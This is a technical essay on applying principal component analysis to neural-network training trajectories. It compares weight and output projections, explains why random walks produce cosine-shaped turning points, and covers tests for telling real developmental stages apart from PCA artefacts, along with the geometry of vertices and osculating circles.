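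If so, the narrowest kernel for the regression network had a standard deviation of 1,500 steps, longer than the whole first stage. Any feature near the end of that stage is an average over much of what came before and after, so its exact date and shape are not very reliable. The language model has a checkpoint every ten steps, so on the same reading its kernel widened from 500 to 1,600 steps. That is still large compared with its shortest stages, which lasted 900 and 2,000 steps.

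Hoogland and colleagues consider whether smoothing could have created the cusps and vertices in their plots. As one safeguard, they interpret a feature only if it appears at the same time in the plots of all pairs of components. This helps, but less than it might seem, because three components give only three plots, each component appears in two of them, and they applied the same smoothing to all three.

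Another check uses the raw outputs. Where the smoothed trajectory seems to bend around a point in function space, they calculate each unsmoothed checkpoint's distance from that point. If the bend is real, the distance should stay nearly constant for a while, and their plots do show such flat stretches. The check is not fully independent, because they used the smoothed curves to help locate the points, but smoothing cannot have produced the flat stretches.

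## Projecting weights or projecting outputs

The same calculation works for any list of numbers computed from a checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues define essential dynamics in this general way and call the version that uses outputs "behavioral". The obvious alternative is to use the weights, and researchers were plotting weight trajectories with PCA years before anyone applied the method to transformers. The two choices can give very different curves for the same training run, because weights can change a lot without affecting any output.

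### One function, many weight settings

In a network with only two weights, $f(x) = a \cdot b \cdot x$, doubling $a$ and halving $b$ changes the weights but not the outputs. Three checkpoints with weights $(a, b)$ of $(1, 4)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(4, 1)$ all compute $4x$, so they are the same point in function space, whatever inputs the researcher chose. PCA on the weights gives them PC1 scores of −2.12, 0 and 2.12, and PC2 scores of 0.24, −0.47 and 0.24. The PC2 score has a turning point at the middle checkpoint, although the outputs are the same at all three.

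Gradient descent with very small steps would not follow this path, because it keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant. But many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Weight decay would push the network from $(1, 4)$ towards $(2, 2)$, where the sum of the squared weights is 8 instead of 17, while the loss kept the product close to 4. That stretch is curved, so PCA would find a turning point in it too.

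Larger networks have the same freedom. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't change the network's behaviour. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard size, makes the overall size of a layer's weights irrelevant to what the network computes. When Li and colleagues trained a nine-layer image classifier with batch normalisation and no weight decay, its weights grew steadily throughout training. PCA on the weights would count that growth as movement. The growth may still affect later learning, because a step of a given size changes the function less when the weights are large.

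Hidden units can also trade places. In a network with two of them,

$$f(x) = b_1\,\phi(a_1 x) + b_2\,\phi(a_2 x),$$

swapping $(a_1, b_1)$ with $(a_2, b_2)$ only changes the order of the sum. A layer of 100 hidden units has about $9 \times 10^{157}$ orderings, all of which give the same function. This does not distort the trajectory of a single run, because each unit keeps its place from one checkpoint to the next. It becomes a problem when a researcher compares runs.

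### From weight changes to output changes

For small changes, the link between the two spaces is the Jacobian $J$, a table of derivatives with one row per recorded output and one column per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which one output changes as one weight changes. If $\delta w$ is a small change in the weights and $\delta f$ is the resulting change in the list of outputs, then

$$\delta f \approx J\,\delta w.$$

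Over a stretch of training short enough for $J$ to stay roughly constant, weights with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ therefore produce outputs with covariance

$$C \approx J\,\Sigma\,J^{T}.$$

Any direction in weight space that $J$ sends to zero drops out of $C$, however much the weights vary along it.

In the two-weight network at $(2, 2)$, with the single input $x = 1$, the Jacobian is $(2,\ 2)$. Suppose the weights vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 along the direction $(1, -1)$ and 0.01 along $(1, 1)$. PC1 of the weights is then $(1, -1)$, with 99 per cent of the variance, but the Jacobian maps it to zero, since $2 - 2 = 0$. To this approximation, all the variance in the output comes from the 1 per cent of the weight variance along $(1, 1)$.

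A linear model's predictions are $Xw$, where each row of $X$ is one input. The Jacobian is therefore $X$ throughout training, and a weight change $\Delta w$ changes the predictions by exactly $X\Delta w$. If the starting weights are random with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the starting predictions have covariance $\sigma^2 XX^{T}$. They vary most along the leading eigenvectors of $XX^{T}$, which reflect the strongest patterns shared across the inputs. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses this case to derive the result of PCA on the pooled prediction trajectories of many randomly initialised linear models.

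A direction that vanishes in $C$ can still change the network's predictions on inputs outside the sample. For the small language model, the Jacobian of the 10,000 recorded logits has 3,355,016 columns, so at least 3,345,016 independent directions leave every recorded logit unchanged to first order. Only some of these are true symmetries. The Jacobian also changes as the network learns, so no single matrix converts the weight curve of a whole run into its output curve.

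### What weight trajectories look like

PCA of weight trajectories goes back at least to a 2003 paper by Marcus Gallagher and Tom Downs, which Li and colleagues cite. Lorch applied it to two small image classifiers in *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA* (2016). One was trained on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with 1,000 snapshots of its 145,578 weights taken five steps apart. The other was trained on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with 2,000 snapshots of its 431,080 weights.

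In every run where the test loss fell as it should, the PC1 score moved in one direction throughout, while the PC2 score rose and then fell, usually turning about halfway through. The pattern held for both networks and for several optimisers and settings. Lorch thought it might reflect dynamics common to all training, but did not know what the components represented. Two years later, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's result on random walks offered a less interesting explanation, since the first two components of a random walk have the same shapes. Some of the later components traced circles and loops, which their theory also predicts.

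The optimiser's settings also affected the curves. Momentum makes each step depend partly on the previous ones, and Lorch's paths were dense and jagged with low momentum but formed smooth arcs with high momentum. Li and colleagues found a more direct effect in the nine-layer classifier, which they recorded once per pass through the training data. When they used small batches and weight decay, the path circled the solution while the step size was large, then bent sharply when they reduced it. A sharp turn in a weight trajectory can thus come from the training schedule, without the network learning a new skill. Outputs can also respond to a change of step size, so anyone who looks for stage boundaries in either space should first check the schedule.

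Li and colleagues also explain why PCA is necessary. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have an expected cosine similarity of roughly $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, or about 0.0004 for a network the size of the small language model. A plot on two random axes therefore misses almost all the movement. The first two principal components captured between 40 and 90 per cent of it, and they concluded that the paths lie in an extremely low-dimensional space.

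That conclusion needs to be checked against a random walk, which, according to Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, has about 60 per cent of its variance in the first component and 80 per cent in the first two. Many of these paths were no more concentrated than that. More recent figures tend to be higher. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) trains a small network with two different physics-based objectives and reports 95 per cent of the variance in the first two components for one and 92 per cent for the other. Both figures are above the random-walk baseline, but steady movement in one direction would be enough to raise them that far.

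*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) directly compares training with a random walk. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but gets new examples right only much later. PC1 held 68 to 83 per cent of the variance in the attention layers' weights, which was 5 to 20 standard deviations above a simulated random walk. The paper concludes that the concentration is not an artefact of smooth trajectories. The comparison does make a random walk without drift very unlikely, but a random walk with a constant drift would also exceed the baseline, because PC1 would capture the drift. The grokking runs used weight decay, which may have supplied such a drift. Weight decay is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because runs without it also had moderately high PC1 shares.

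Explained variance is also a poor guide to what a component does for the network. A better test is to rebuild the network from a few components and see how well it works. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports such a test for grokking models of several sizes, the largest with 2.2 million weights. Between two and six components of the weight trajectory were enough to restore the final model to 95 per cent of its original accuracy. Some models needed more than 30 to reach 99 per cent, mainly because of one task, computing $x^2 + y^2$ modulo 97. The last few points of accuracy on that task depended on many components that each explained little variance, and a plot of two or three components leaves these out.

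Even this test is easier to pass than it sounds, because the components are partly fitted to the final model, which is part of the trajectory that defines them. The result shows that the finished weights lie close to a low-dimensional plane through the path, but not whether a network could have learned the task while confined to that plane.

### Where the gradient points and where the network learns

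Other work looked for a small subspace in the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It starts from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The loss curves most steeply along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. In a classifier with $k$ classes, about $k$ eigenvalues are much larger than the rest.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in those $k$ directions. For a network with two hidden layers and roughly 90,000 weights, trained on handwritten digits, $k$ is ten. The share started small and quickly rose close to one. The same happened in two types of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The ten-dimensional subspace also changed little after about the first hundred steps, while the subspace spanned by the next ten eigenvectors kept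 changing.

For a wider range of cases, Gur-Ari and colleagues used a cheaper measure, the cosine of the angle between the gradient $g$ and the Hessian times the gradient:

$$\frac{g^{T}Hg}{\|g\|\,\|Hg\|}$$

Gur-Ari and colleagues estimated that a random vector inside the top subspace would score about 0.87, and one in the whole weight space close to zero. The networks scored between 0.86 and 0.99, even when the labels were random. They reasoned that if almost all of the gradient lies in a few directions, steps restricted to those directions should lower the loss almost as fast as full steps, so learning may happen there.

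Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained three small classifiers, including a transformer, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step. Once the gradient had aligned with the top subspace, they removed the part of every update outside it, and the loss stopped falling. When they instead removed the part inside the subspace, which was most of the update, the networks kept learning as well as before. The convolutional network was at only about 53 per cent training accuracy when they made the switch, so the effect was not confined to the end of training. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reproduces the finding, although training without the top subspace from the first step was often unstable at larger step sizes.

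Song and colleagues trace the alignment to the noise in SGD. It vanished when they switched to the exact gradient of the full training set and returned when they switched back. They illustrate the cause with a loss shaped like a steep valley, here with weights $p$ and $q$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1000\,p^2 + q^2)$$

Both weights start at 1. The steep weight $p$ falls almost to zero within a few dozen steps, while $q$ shrinks by only 0.01 per cent per step. The noise in the example keeps $p$ jittering by about 2 per cent of $q$. While $q$ is still close to 1, the gradient is about $(20, 1)$, so more than 99 per cent of its squared length lies along $p$, even though the lasting progress comes from the slow movement along $q$.

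This is no reason to reject PCA of weight trajectories, which ranks directions by how far apart the checkpoints are along them. A large gradient component that reverses from step to step produces little net displacement, so it ranks low. Over 30,000 steps in the valley, $q$ falls from 1 to about 0.05 and accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variance in the weights, so PC1 would be almost exactly $q$. Song and colleagues themselves note that other researchers trained an image classifier in a 15-dimensional subspace, chosen from optimisation paths, without losing test accuracy. In a real network, however, the long displacements that PCA finds may also include changes of scale that do not affect the outputs.

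### Comparing runs from different seeds

Lorch asked whether it would be useful to apply one PCA to several runs, but left the question open. A seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, including its starting weights. In weight space, the starting points of two runs with different seeds are nearly at right angles, and a hidden unit in one run has no particular relation to the unit with the same number in the other. A joint PCA is therefore likely to separate the checkpoints mainly by run.

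*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) shows this in finished networks rather than checkpoints. The researchers trained 350 models on one dataset and 560 on another, using data from different periods and several seeds, and applied PCA to the weights of each model's final layers. At first the models clustered by seed. After the researchers aligned the hidden units, whose order is arbitrary, the models clustered by the period of their data and formed a coherent path through time. But the first three components still held only about 11 per cent of the variance in the weights for each dataset.

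Researchers don't need to align networks to compare them in function space, because coordinate 500, for example, is the same output on the same input for every network, whatever its seed, its size or the order of its hidden units. Olsson and colleagues relied on this to plot transformers of different depths together. They built on a 2010 study in which Erhan and colleagues investigated why unsupervised pre-training helps deep networks.

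A point in function space need not come from a neural network. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll and colleagues plotted the predictions of two standard statistical formulas alongside the trajectories of their transformers. The formulas have no transformer weights, so they could not be included in a weight-space plot. Jialin Mao and colleagues reported in 2024 that the predictions of many different networks follow a shared low-dimensional manifold, and *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) cites work of this kind to justify summarising training in a few dimensions.

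### What each choice leaves out

Projecting outputs can miss internal changes. In the small language model, Hoogland and colleagues found that the attention heads which later form the induction circuit begin to share information channels near step 900. This was well before any measurable sign of the circuit appeared in the outputs. A record of the attention patterns would also have missed this change, because the heads develop their characteristic patterns only after step 6,500. Other internal changes may affect behaviour only slightly, such as the collapse of many normalisation weights to zero late in the training of the regression networks.

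All of these changes appear in the weights, but a small but important one, such as the early link between two attention heads, might account for too little of the variance to show up in the leading components. Lorch suggested plotting single layers or filters separately, which would make a local change a larger share of the variance. This helps only if a researcher already suspects where to look, so it loses some of PCA's advantage over a targeted test.

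Outputs take much less storage than weights. The language model's 5,000 checkpoints contain about 17 billion weights, or 67 gigabytes at four bytes each, while the recorded logits amount to 50 million numbers, or 0.2 gigabytes. A researcher could record the outputs during training and discard most of the checkpoints, but would then have to choose the inputs in advance and could not check later whether different inputs give a different curve.

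Outputs are the better default for finding stage boundaries, because a turn in their curve at least reflects a change in what the network does on the recorded inputs. A turn that appears only in the weights could be a reorganisation, a rescaling or a change of step size, and telling these apart takes another measurement. The LLC can help, because it depends on how the loss responds when the weights move. Suppose the loss in the two-weight network depends only on the outputs and the correct answer is $4x$. The LLC is then 1/2 at $(1, 4)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(4, 1)$, so it would not reflect the turn in the weights.

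## Turning points that principal component analysis creates by itself

In the five-checkpoint example, the PC2 score rises and then falls because learning switches from one input to the other. PCA gives nearly the same curve for a random walk, which has no stages because each step is independent of the ones before. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein worked out the exact shape of that curve. Interpreting turning points as stage boundaries therefore requires evidence that PCA did not create them by itself.

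### Why a random walk seems to be going somewhere

A random walk in one dimension wanders back and forth with no apparent direction. The post *the purposeful drunkard*, on the forum LessWrong, plots random walks in higher dimensions, each on its own first two principal components. In 5 dimensions, the path still looks random. With 250 points in 25 dimensions, it looks surprisingly orderly, and in 500 dimensions it moves smoothly from left to right along PC1 while going down and then up along PC2.

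Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so hardly any step of a random walk undoes an earlier one. If every step has length one, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two points of the walk is about the number of steps between them. Points 100 steps apart, for example, are always about 10 units apart. These distances determine the walk's shape, so every long walk in enough dimensions has nearly the same shape. Chance affects only the walk's orientation, and PCA removes that difference by fitting its axes to the walk.

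The proof assumes far more dimensions than steps. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, most of the scores differed from the prediction by less than the width of the plotted line. They found the same shapes, with some added noise, even with 1,000 steps in 1,000 dimensions and larger steps in some directions than in others. The small language model's function space has twice as many dimensions as the run has checkpoints, so a similar result could apply to it.

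### Why the scores are cosines

The small matrix $G$ of inner products gives the scores directly. Put the start of the walk at the origin. Two points $x_s$ and $x_t$ share their first $\min(s,t)$ steps, and the remaining steps are at right angles to everything else, so their inner product is $\min(s,t)$. Let $g$ be an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$. Its entries are the PC scores up to a constant factor, and they add up to zero because of the centring. They satisfy

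$$\lambda\, g_s = \sum_t \min(s,t)\, g_t + c,$$

where the constant $c$ also comes from the centring. Moving from $s$ to $s+1$ raises $\min(s,t)$ by one for every $t$ later than $s$ and leaves it alone for the rest:

$$\lambda\,(g_{s+1} - g_s) = \sum_{t>s} g_t$$

Subtracting the same equation for the previous step gives

$$\lambda\,(g_{s+1} - 2g_s + g_{s-1}) = -\,g_s.$$

The left side measures how sharply the score bends, and the equation makes the bend proportional to the score, with the opposite sign. A weight on a spring obeys the same law, and the solutions are waves. The equation before it also sets the slope at the two ends. At the end of the walk, no later entries remain to add up. At the start, the sum covers all the entries, which add up to zero. The score is therefore flat at both ends, and the only waves that fit are

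$$g_k(t) \propto \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

for a walk of $n$ steps. The $k$-th score contains $k$ half-periods of a cosine. Putting the wave back into the equation gives an eigenvalue of about $n^2/(\pi^2k^2)$ for a long walk. The total variance of the centred walk is about $n^2/6$, so the explained variance of component $k$ is

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive the same formula differently. They divide by the total for the uncentred walk, $n(n+1)/2$, and then rescale the shares to sum to one.

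| Component | Explained variance | Turning points, as a fraction of the walk |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 61% | none |
| PC2 | 15% | 1/2 |
| PC3 | 7% | 1/3 and 2/3 |

These shares are close to the 56, 15 and 7 per cent that Hoogland and colleagues found for the language model, but this does not mean that the training run is a random walk. One commenter on the LessWrong post claims that PC1 tends to hold at least 61 per cent of a random walk's variance, however many dimensions the walk has. This is true on average, and the share rises as the number of dimensions falls, reaching 100 per cent in one dimension.

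### Lissajous curves

A Lissajous curve is the path of a point whose horizontal and vertical positions both follow sine or cosine waves. Every plot of two scores from the random walk is a curve of this kind. For PC1 and PC2, the identity $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$ turns the pair of waves into

$$y_2 = \frac{y_1^2}{A} - \frac{A}{2},$$

where $A$ is the largest PC1 score. This is a parabola, and the walk reaches its turn exactly halfway through, when the PC1 score is zero. The plot of PC1 against PC3 is an S-shaped curve, and the plot of PC2 against PC3 crosses itself once and forms a loop.

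For a run of 50,000 steps, like the language model's, a walk with equal steps between evenly spaced checkpoints would put the PC2 turn at step 25,000 and the PC3 turns near steps 16,700 and 33,300. The walk would therefore not produce a simultaneous turn in PC2 and PC3, which matters because Hoogland and colleagues look for features that appear at the same time in the plots of all pairs of components.

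### Unequal steps and uneven checkpoints

All of this assumes that the distance between one checkpoint and the next stays the same. In training, the early changes are often much larger than the late ones. If $\ell_{s+1}$ is the length of the step from $s$ to $s+1$, the equation for the slope becomes

$$\lambda\,(g_{s+1} - g_s) = \ell_{s+1}^{\,2} \sum_{t>s} g_t .$$

The solutions are now stretched and squeezed waves, but by standard results on equations of this type they keep the same pattern of turns. PC1 still has none, PC2 has one and PC3 has two, and the PC2 turn always lies between the two PC3 turns. The times of the turns do change: if the steps are three times as long in the first half of the walk as in the second, the PC2 score turns a third of the way through and the PC3 score turns at 21 and 42 per cent. The explained variances become 69, 12 and 5 per cent.

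Uneven spacing has a similar effect, because the squared distance between two checkpoints of a random walk grows in proportion to the number of training steps between them. If a researcher saves half the checkpoints at even intervals in the first tenth of training, and the other half at even intervals in the rest, the PC2 turn moves from 50 to 40 per cent of the way through training, even though the walk is unchanged. So the timing of a turn depends partly on when the researcher saved the network. This may be one reason why Carroll and colleagues got different curves from linearly and logarithmically spaced checkpoints.

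If most of the movement happens in a short period, all the components turn within that period. Smoothing could then make the turning points of PC2 and PC3 look simultaneous, so a rough coincidence is much weaker evidence than an exact one.

### Drift, momentum and a restoring force

The gradient pushes the network towards lower loss, so training is not a pure random walk. The simplest correction is to add a constant drift to the walk, which PC1 captures. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that in a long walk the other components then behave as they would without drift. The PC2 score still turns halfway through. In the idealised case, it follows the same cosine however strong the drift is, because scores on different components must be uncorrelated and this cosine is already uncorrelated with a steady rise. A run's turns may therefore come from PCA even if the run is shown to be more directed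 than a random walk.

Momentum has even less effect. In a very long walk, each component explains the same share of the variance as it does without momentum. In a shorter walk, the first components explain slightly more and the rest slightly less.

A restoring force makes more difference. At each step, the walk first moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way back towards a fixed point and then takes its random step:

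$$x_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

This is a simple model of noisy training near a minimum of the loss, where the slope grows with distance. Starting from the minimum, the walk at first moves away as if there were no force. After about $1/(2\alpha)$ steps, for small $\alpha$, the pull is strong enough to stop it from getting any further away. One might expect it to keep returning to the minimum, but in many dimensions it almost never does. It wanders around a sphere of radius

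$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}},$$

measured in lengths of the random step. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the radius is about 22.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps with forces of several strengths. With $\alpha = 0.0001$ the curves were almost identical to those of a free walk, with $\alpha = 0.001$ they began to differ visibly, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ they no longer had the free walk's shapes. In a real network, the force is much stronger in some directions than in others. The walk soon stops spreading along the steep directions but keeps spreading along the flat ones, which then dominate the PCA. A few flat directions can be enough to reproduce the curves of a free walk.

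### Curves from real training runs

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then compared their theory with two image classifiers, using the classifiers' weights, not their outputs. One was a linear model trained for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10. The other was ResNet-50-v2, which has about 25 million weights, trained for 150,000 steps on the much larger ImageNet dataset. They examined each full run and separate stretches from its beginning, middle and end. Because PCA on 25 million coordinates was impractical, they first randomly projected the ResNet's weights into 30,000 dimensions.

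In the middle of training, the ResNet's curves looked almost the same as a random walk's. The main difference was extra variance along PC1, which bent the two ends of the parabola slightly outwards. The researchers interpret this as movement in a consistent direction over long periods. The resemblance weakened late in training, when PC1 dominated. The linear model's movement was more directed than a random walk's at the start, and by the end its higher components were mostly noise, as in a walk that has settled around its minimum.

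Their last experiment comes closest to a controlled test. They trained a linear regression model on artificial data with 10,000 input dimensions, all equally important. This task has no stages, because the model approaches every part of the answer at the same average rate. The steps shrank exponentially during training. The researchers fitted the decay rate and simulated a random walk whose steps shrank at that rate. The two sets of curves looked very similar, and they also resembled the curves for the full runs of both image classifiers.

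These comparisons, mostly made by eye, show that PCA can produce the same turns for a network in training and for a process without stages. The ResNet may still have learned some things in distinct stages. The theory applies whether the coordinates are weights or outputs, but a network's outputs may move in a more consistent direction than its weights, which respond to every noisy batch of data.

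### The same effect in proteins and neuroscience

Biophysicists had described this problem almost two decades earlier, in Berk Hess's 2000 paper *Similarities between principal components of protein dynamics and random diffusion*, which Carroll and colleagues cite as a proof of the cosine result in continuous time. For proteins, a cosine-shaped score is a sign that the simulation may be too short, because the molecule may still be diffusing away from its starting shape. What looks like a slow, directed motion may not appear in a second simulation.

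Hess later proposed a measure called cosine content. For a score $y_k(t)$ recorded from time 0 to $T$, it is

$$c_k = \frac{2}{T}\,\frac{\left(\int_0^T \cos(\pi k t/T)\; y_k(t)\,dt\right)^2}{\int_0^T y_k(t)^2\,dt}.$$

The cosine content equals 1 if the score is exactly the cosine that a random walk would give and 0 if the two are unrelated. It is easy to compute for a training run, but neither a high nor a low value shows whether a turn is real. In a continuous version of the five-checkpoint example, a network learns A at a steady rate for half the run and then B at the same rate. The PC1 score is a straight line and the PC2 score is a symmetrical peak. Both have a cosine content of 0.99, almost the same as for a random walk, even though the stage change is real. In the random walk with longer steps in its first half, the cosine content of PC2 is only 0.37, although that walk has no stages.

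Neuroscientists have a similar problem with recordings over time. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA can find waves in data that contain none. One cause is smoothness, because the components tend to oscillate when neighbouring moments resemble each other. A network's neighbouring checkpoints do, since training changes the outputs a little at a time. The other cause is a pattern that recurs with different delays. Konstantin (2012) had demonstrated this in a blog post using 1,000 randomly shifted copies of one signal, whose leading components were all sine and cosine waves. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording's commentary on Shinn's paper, stresses that methods like PCA optimise a particular statistical feature of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

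Researchers who work on neural networks have made this mistake too. The LessWrong post describes follow-up work in which its author and Nina Panickssery studied a network that did modular addition. They ran a noisy sampler of the kind used to estimate the LLC and plotted its path on the first two components. They saw a regular curve and concluded that the sampler was drifting in some hidden direction, although all their other measurements suggested that it was not. The author recognised the pattern only after plotting random walks. The post also mentions similar plots of a network's activations from layer to layer, which people had interpreted as showing one behaviour that develops with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers.

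### When a turn may still be meaningful

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll and colleagues accept the criticism and warn that turning points can arise without a meaningful signal, so independent information should ideally corroborate them. They treat the turns in their own PC2 curves as meaningful only because they match trends in a separate measure, the networks' loss on regression tasks from outside the training set. They also argue that even if the general shape is a deformed Lissajous curve, the differences between networks trained on different data need an explanation.

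A commenter on the LessWrong post went further in defending the turns, arguing that if a process develops in stages, PCA tends to make PC1 a "developmental clock" that tracks developmental progress rather than the number of training steps. The PC2 score would then turn near the midpoint of development, even if that is far from the middle of the run. The commenter had only a partial proof and advised readers to treat the idea with caution.

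The idea is plausible, but a clock of this kind can also appear without stages. In the random walk with longer early steps, PC2 turns a third of the way through the run, exactly when PC1 reaches the midpoint of its range. This match therefore cannot show that a process has stages, though it might help date a boundary between stages once other evidence has shown that one exists.

### Tests that could separate the two

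The most direct test is a random-walk surrogate, an artificial trajectory with the same step lengths as the real one but no stages. To build it, the researcher measures the distance between each checkpoint's outputs and the next, then takes steps of the same lengths in random directions. The surrogate goes through the same PCA and smoothing as the real data. Repeating this many times shows when turns occur in random walks with these step lengths. A real turn at a clearly different time would need another explanation.

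Matching the step lengths works badly if the outputs jitter around a slowly moving path, because the surrogate then adds up the jitter and travels much too far. The researcher can check for this by comparing checkpoints that are increasingly far apart. When the gap between two checkpoints doubles, the squared distance between them doubles in a random walk with equal steps, quadruples under steady movement in one direction, and stays the same under pure jitter.

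The random-walk comparisons in Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's paper and in the 2026 work on grokking all used weights. The literature seems to contain neither a matched surrogate nor a cosine-content test for the outputs of a transformer. Both would take little computation, since they need only the recorded outputs and some linear algebra.

Another commenter on the LessWrong post suggests a permutation test, which shuffles the data to break up their correlations and compares the eigenvalues before and after. This test would not rule out a random walk, because shuffling the checkpoints separately for each output destroys the continuity of the path, and a random walk is also continuous. A random walk's PC1 share of 61 per cent would therefore look highly significant next to the shuffled data.

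Training again from other seeds is a weak test of whether turning points are meaningful if each run gets its own PCA. High-dimensional random walks all have the same shape, so separate PCAs of five random walks would give five matching curves. The turns would also come at similar times if the runs had similar step sizes. Putting all the runs into one PCA is a better test. Independent random walks move at right angles to each other, so their curves would not follow the same path on shared axes. If the networks' curves did follow the same path, that would show that their outputs change in a common direction, though not necessarily in stages. Hoogland and colleagues trained their regression network from five seeds but their language model from only one.

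Testing on held-out inputs has a similar weakness. Shinn found that ordinary cross-validation, which checks whether a pattern also appears in data left out of the analysis, does not detect phantom oscillations. Carroll and colleagues' check with different numbers of sequences is also inconclusive, because a random walk would pass it. Comparing inputs that require a suspected skill with inputs that do not would be more informative. If the skill causes the turn, the turn should be much weaker or occur at a different time on inputs that do not require the skill.

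For transformer outputs, researchers have so far guarded against artificial turns mainly by comparing the curve with an independent measure, such as the LLC or the loss on unfamiliar tasks. But a turn may well fall near a real change by chance, because PCA of a random walk always produces one turn in PC2 and two in PC3, and a network usually changes in several ways during training. A match is stronger evidence if the researcher dates the change without looking at the curve and the turn falls closer to that date than the surrogates' turns do.

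## Cusps, vertices and forms: the geometry of the projected curve

PCA produces turning points in single scores even without stages, so Hoogland and colleagues look for a more demanding feature, which they call a form. Roughly, a form is a point in function space that the developmental trajectory seems to bend around at the same time in every plot of two PC scores. They make this precise with classical results on how closely a plane curve can follow a circle. The results are sound, but of the two definitions of a form that the 2024 paper builds on them, one fits almost every moment of training and the other fits only moments when the curve stops.

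### Order of contact

Suppose a point moves along a plane curve $\gamma(t)$, and let $Q$ be a fixed point. The squared distance between them is

$$D(t) = \|\gamma(t) - Q\|^2 .$$

If the curve followed a circle around $Q$, this distance would never change. The order of contact measures how nearly constant the distance is around a time $t_0$. The curve has contact of order at least $k$ with the circle around $Q$ through $\gamma(t_0)$ if the first $k-1$ derivatives of $D$ are zero at $t_0$. With order 1 the curve crosses the circle at an angle, with order 2 it is tangent to the circle, and with order 3 it also has the same curvature. Hoogland and colleagues refer readers to Bruce and Giblin's textbook *Curves and Singularities* (1992) for the background. In some other books the order is one lower, so the 2024 paper's order 4 is order 3 there.

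The paper's example is the parabola $\gamma(t) = (t,\ 1-t^2)$ at $t = 0$. For a point $Q = (0, c)$ on the vertical axis,

$$D(t) = t^2 + (1 - t^2 - c)^2 = (1-c)^2 + (2c-1)\,t^2 + t^4 .$$

For most values of $c$, the term in $t^2$ remains and the contact has order 2. At $c = 1/2$ it disappears, which leaves

$$D(t) = \tfrac14 + t^4 .$$

The parabola therefore has contact of order 4 with the circle of radius 1/2 around (0, 1/2). The paper later mistakenly gives the centre as (0, 1), which is the point on the parabola itself. ThatsMaths' *The Evolute* (2018) independently finds the same centre, (0, 1/2), for the parabola $(t, t^2)$, the mirror image of this one in the line $y = 1/2$.

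### Osculating circles and vertices

At almost every point of a plane curve, exactly one circle has contact of order 3 or higher. This is the osculating circle. Setting the first two derivatives of $D$ to zero gives two equations, which fix the two coordinates of the centre. The centre lies at right angles to the direction of motion, at a distance

$$R = \frac{\text{speed}^2}{\text{sideways acceleration}} ,$$

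where sideways acceleration is the part of the acceleration at right angles to the motion. The curvature is $1/R$, so a small circle means a tight bend.

At $t = 1/2$, the centre of the parabola's osculating circle is $(-1/2, -1/4)$. With $u = t - 1/2$, the squared distance from that centre is

$$D = 2 + 2u^3 + u^4 .$$

The contact has order 3. Because $u^3$ changes sign, the curve crosses from the inside of the circle to the outside. But the curve stays outside the circle before and after $t = 0$, because $1/4 + t^4$ is never less than $1/4$.

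A point with contact of order 4 or higher is a vertex. Giblin, Reeve and Uribe-Vargas use the same definition and note that the radius of curvature has a critical value there, so its rate of change is zero. A vertex must satisfy a third equation, but the centre has only two coordinates, so vertices normally occur only at isolated points.

A vertex need not be a sharp turn. An ellipse four units long and two units wide has four vertices, two at its ends, where the radius of curvature is 1/2, and two at the middle of its long sides, where the curve is flattest and the radius is 4. Every smooth closed plane curve that doesn't cross itself has at least four vertices (ThatsMaths). The parabola that PCA produces from a random walk also has one, halfway through, so a vertex in a single plot is weak evidence of a stage boundary.

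Vertices also depend on the scale of the axes. Stretching a circle along one axis turns it into an ellipse, which has four distinct vertices. Rescaling each PC score to the same variance would therefore give the same trajectory different vertices.

### Finding vertices from the evolute

Hoogland and colleagues draw the osculating circles at many points of each projected curve and look for circles that stand out because many of them nearly coincide. They also draw the evolute, the curve that the centres of these circles trace. For the parabola, the centre at time $t$ is

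$$\left(-4t^3,\ \tfrac12 - 3t^2\right).$$

Between $t = 0$ and $t = 0.1$ the centre moves only 0.03 units, but between $t = 0.5$ and $t = 0.6$ it moves 0.49. The circles near $t = 0$ therefore lie almost on top of each other and look like one thick line. Away from vertices, each circle lies inside the next without touching it, and the circles are further apart.

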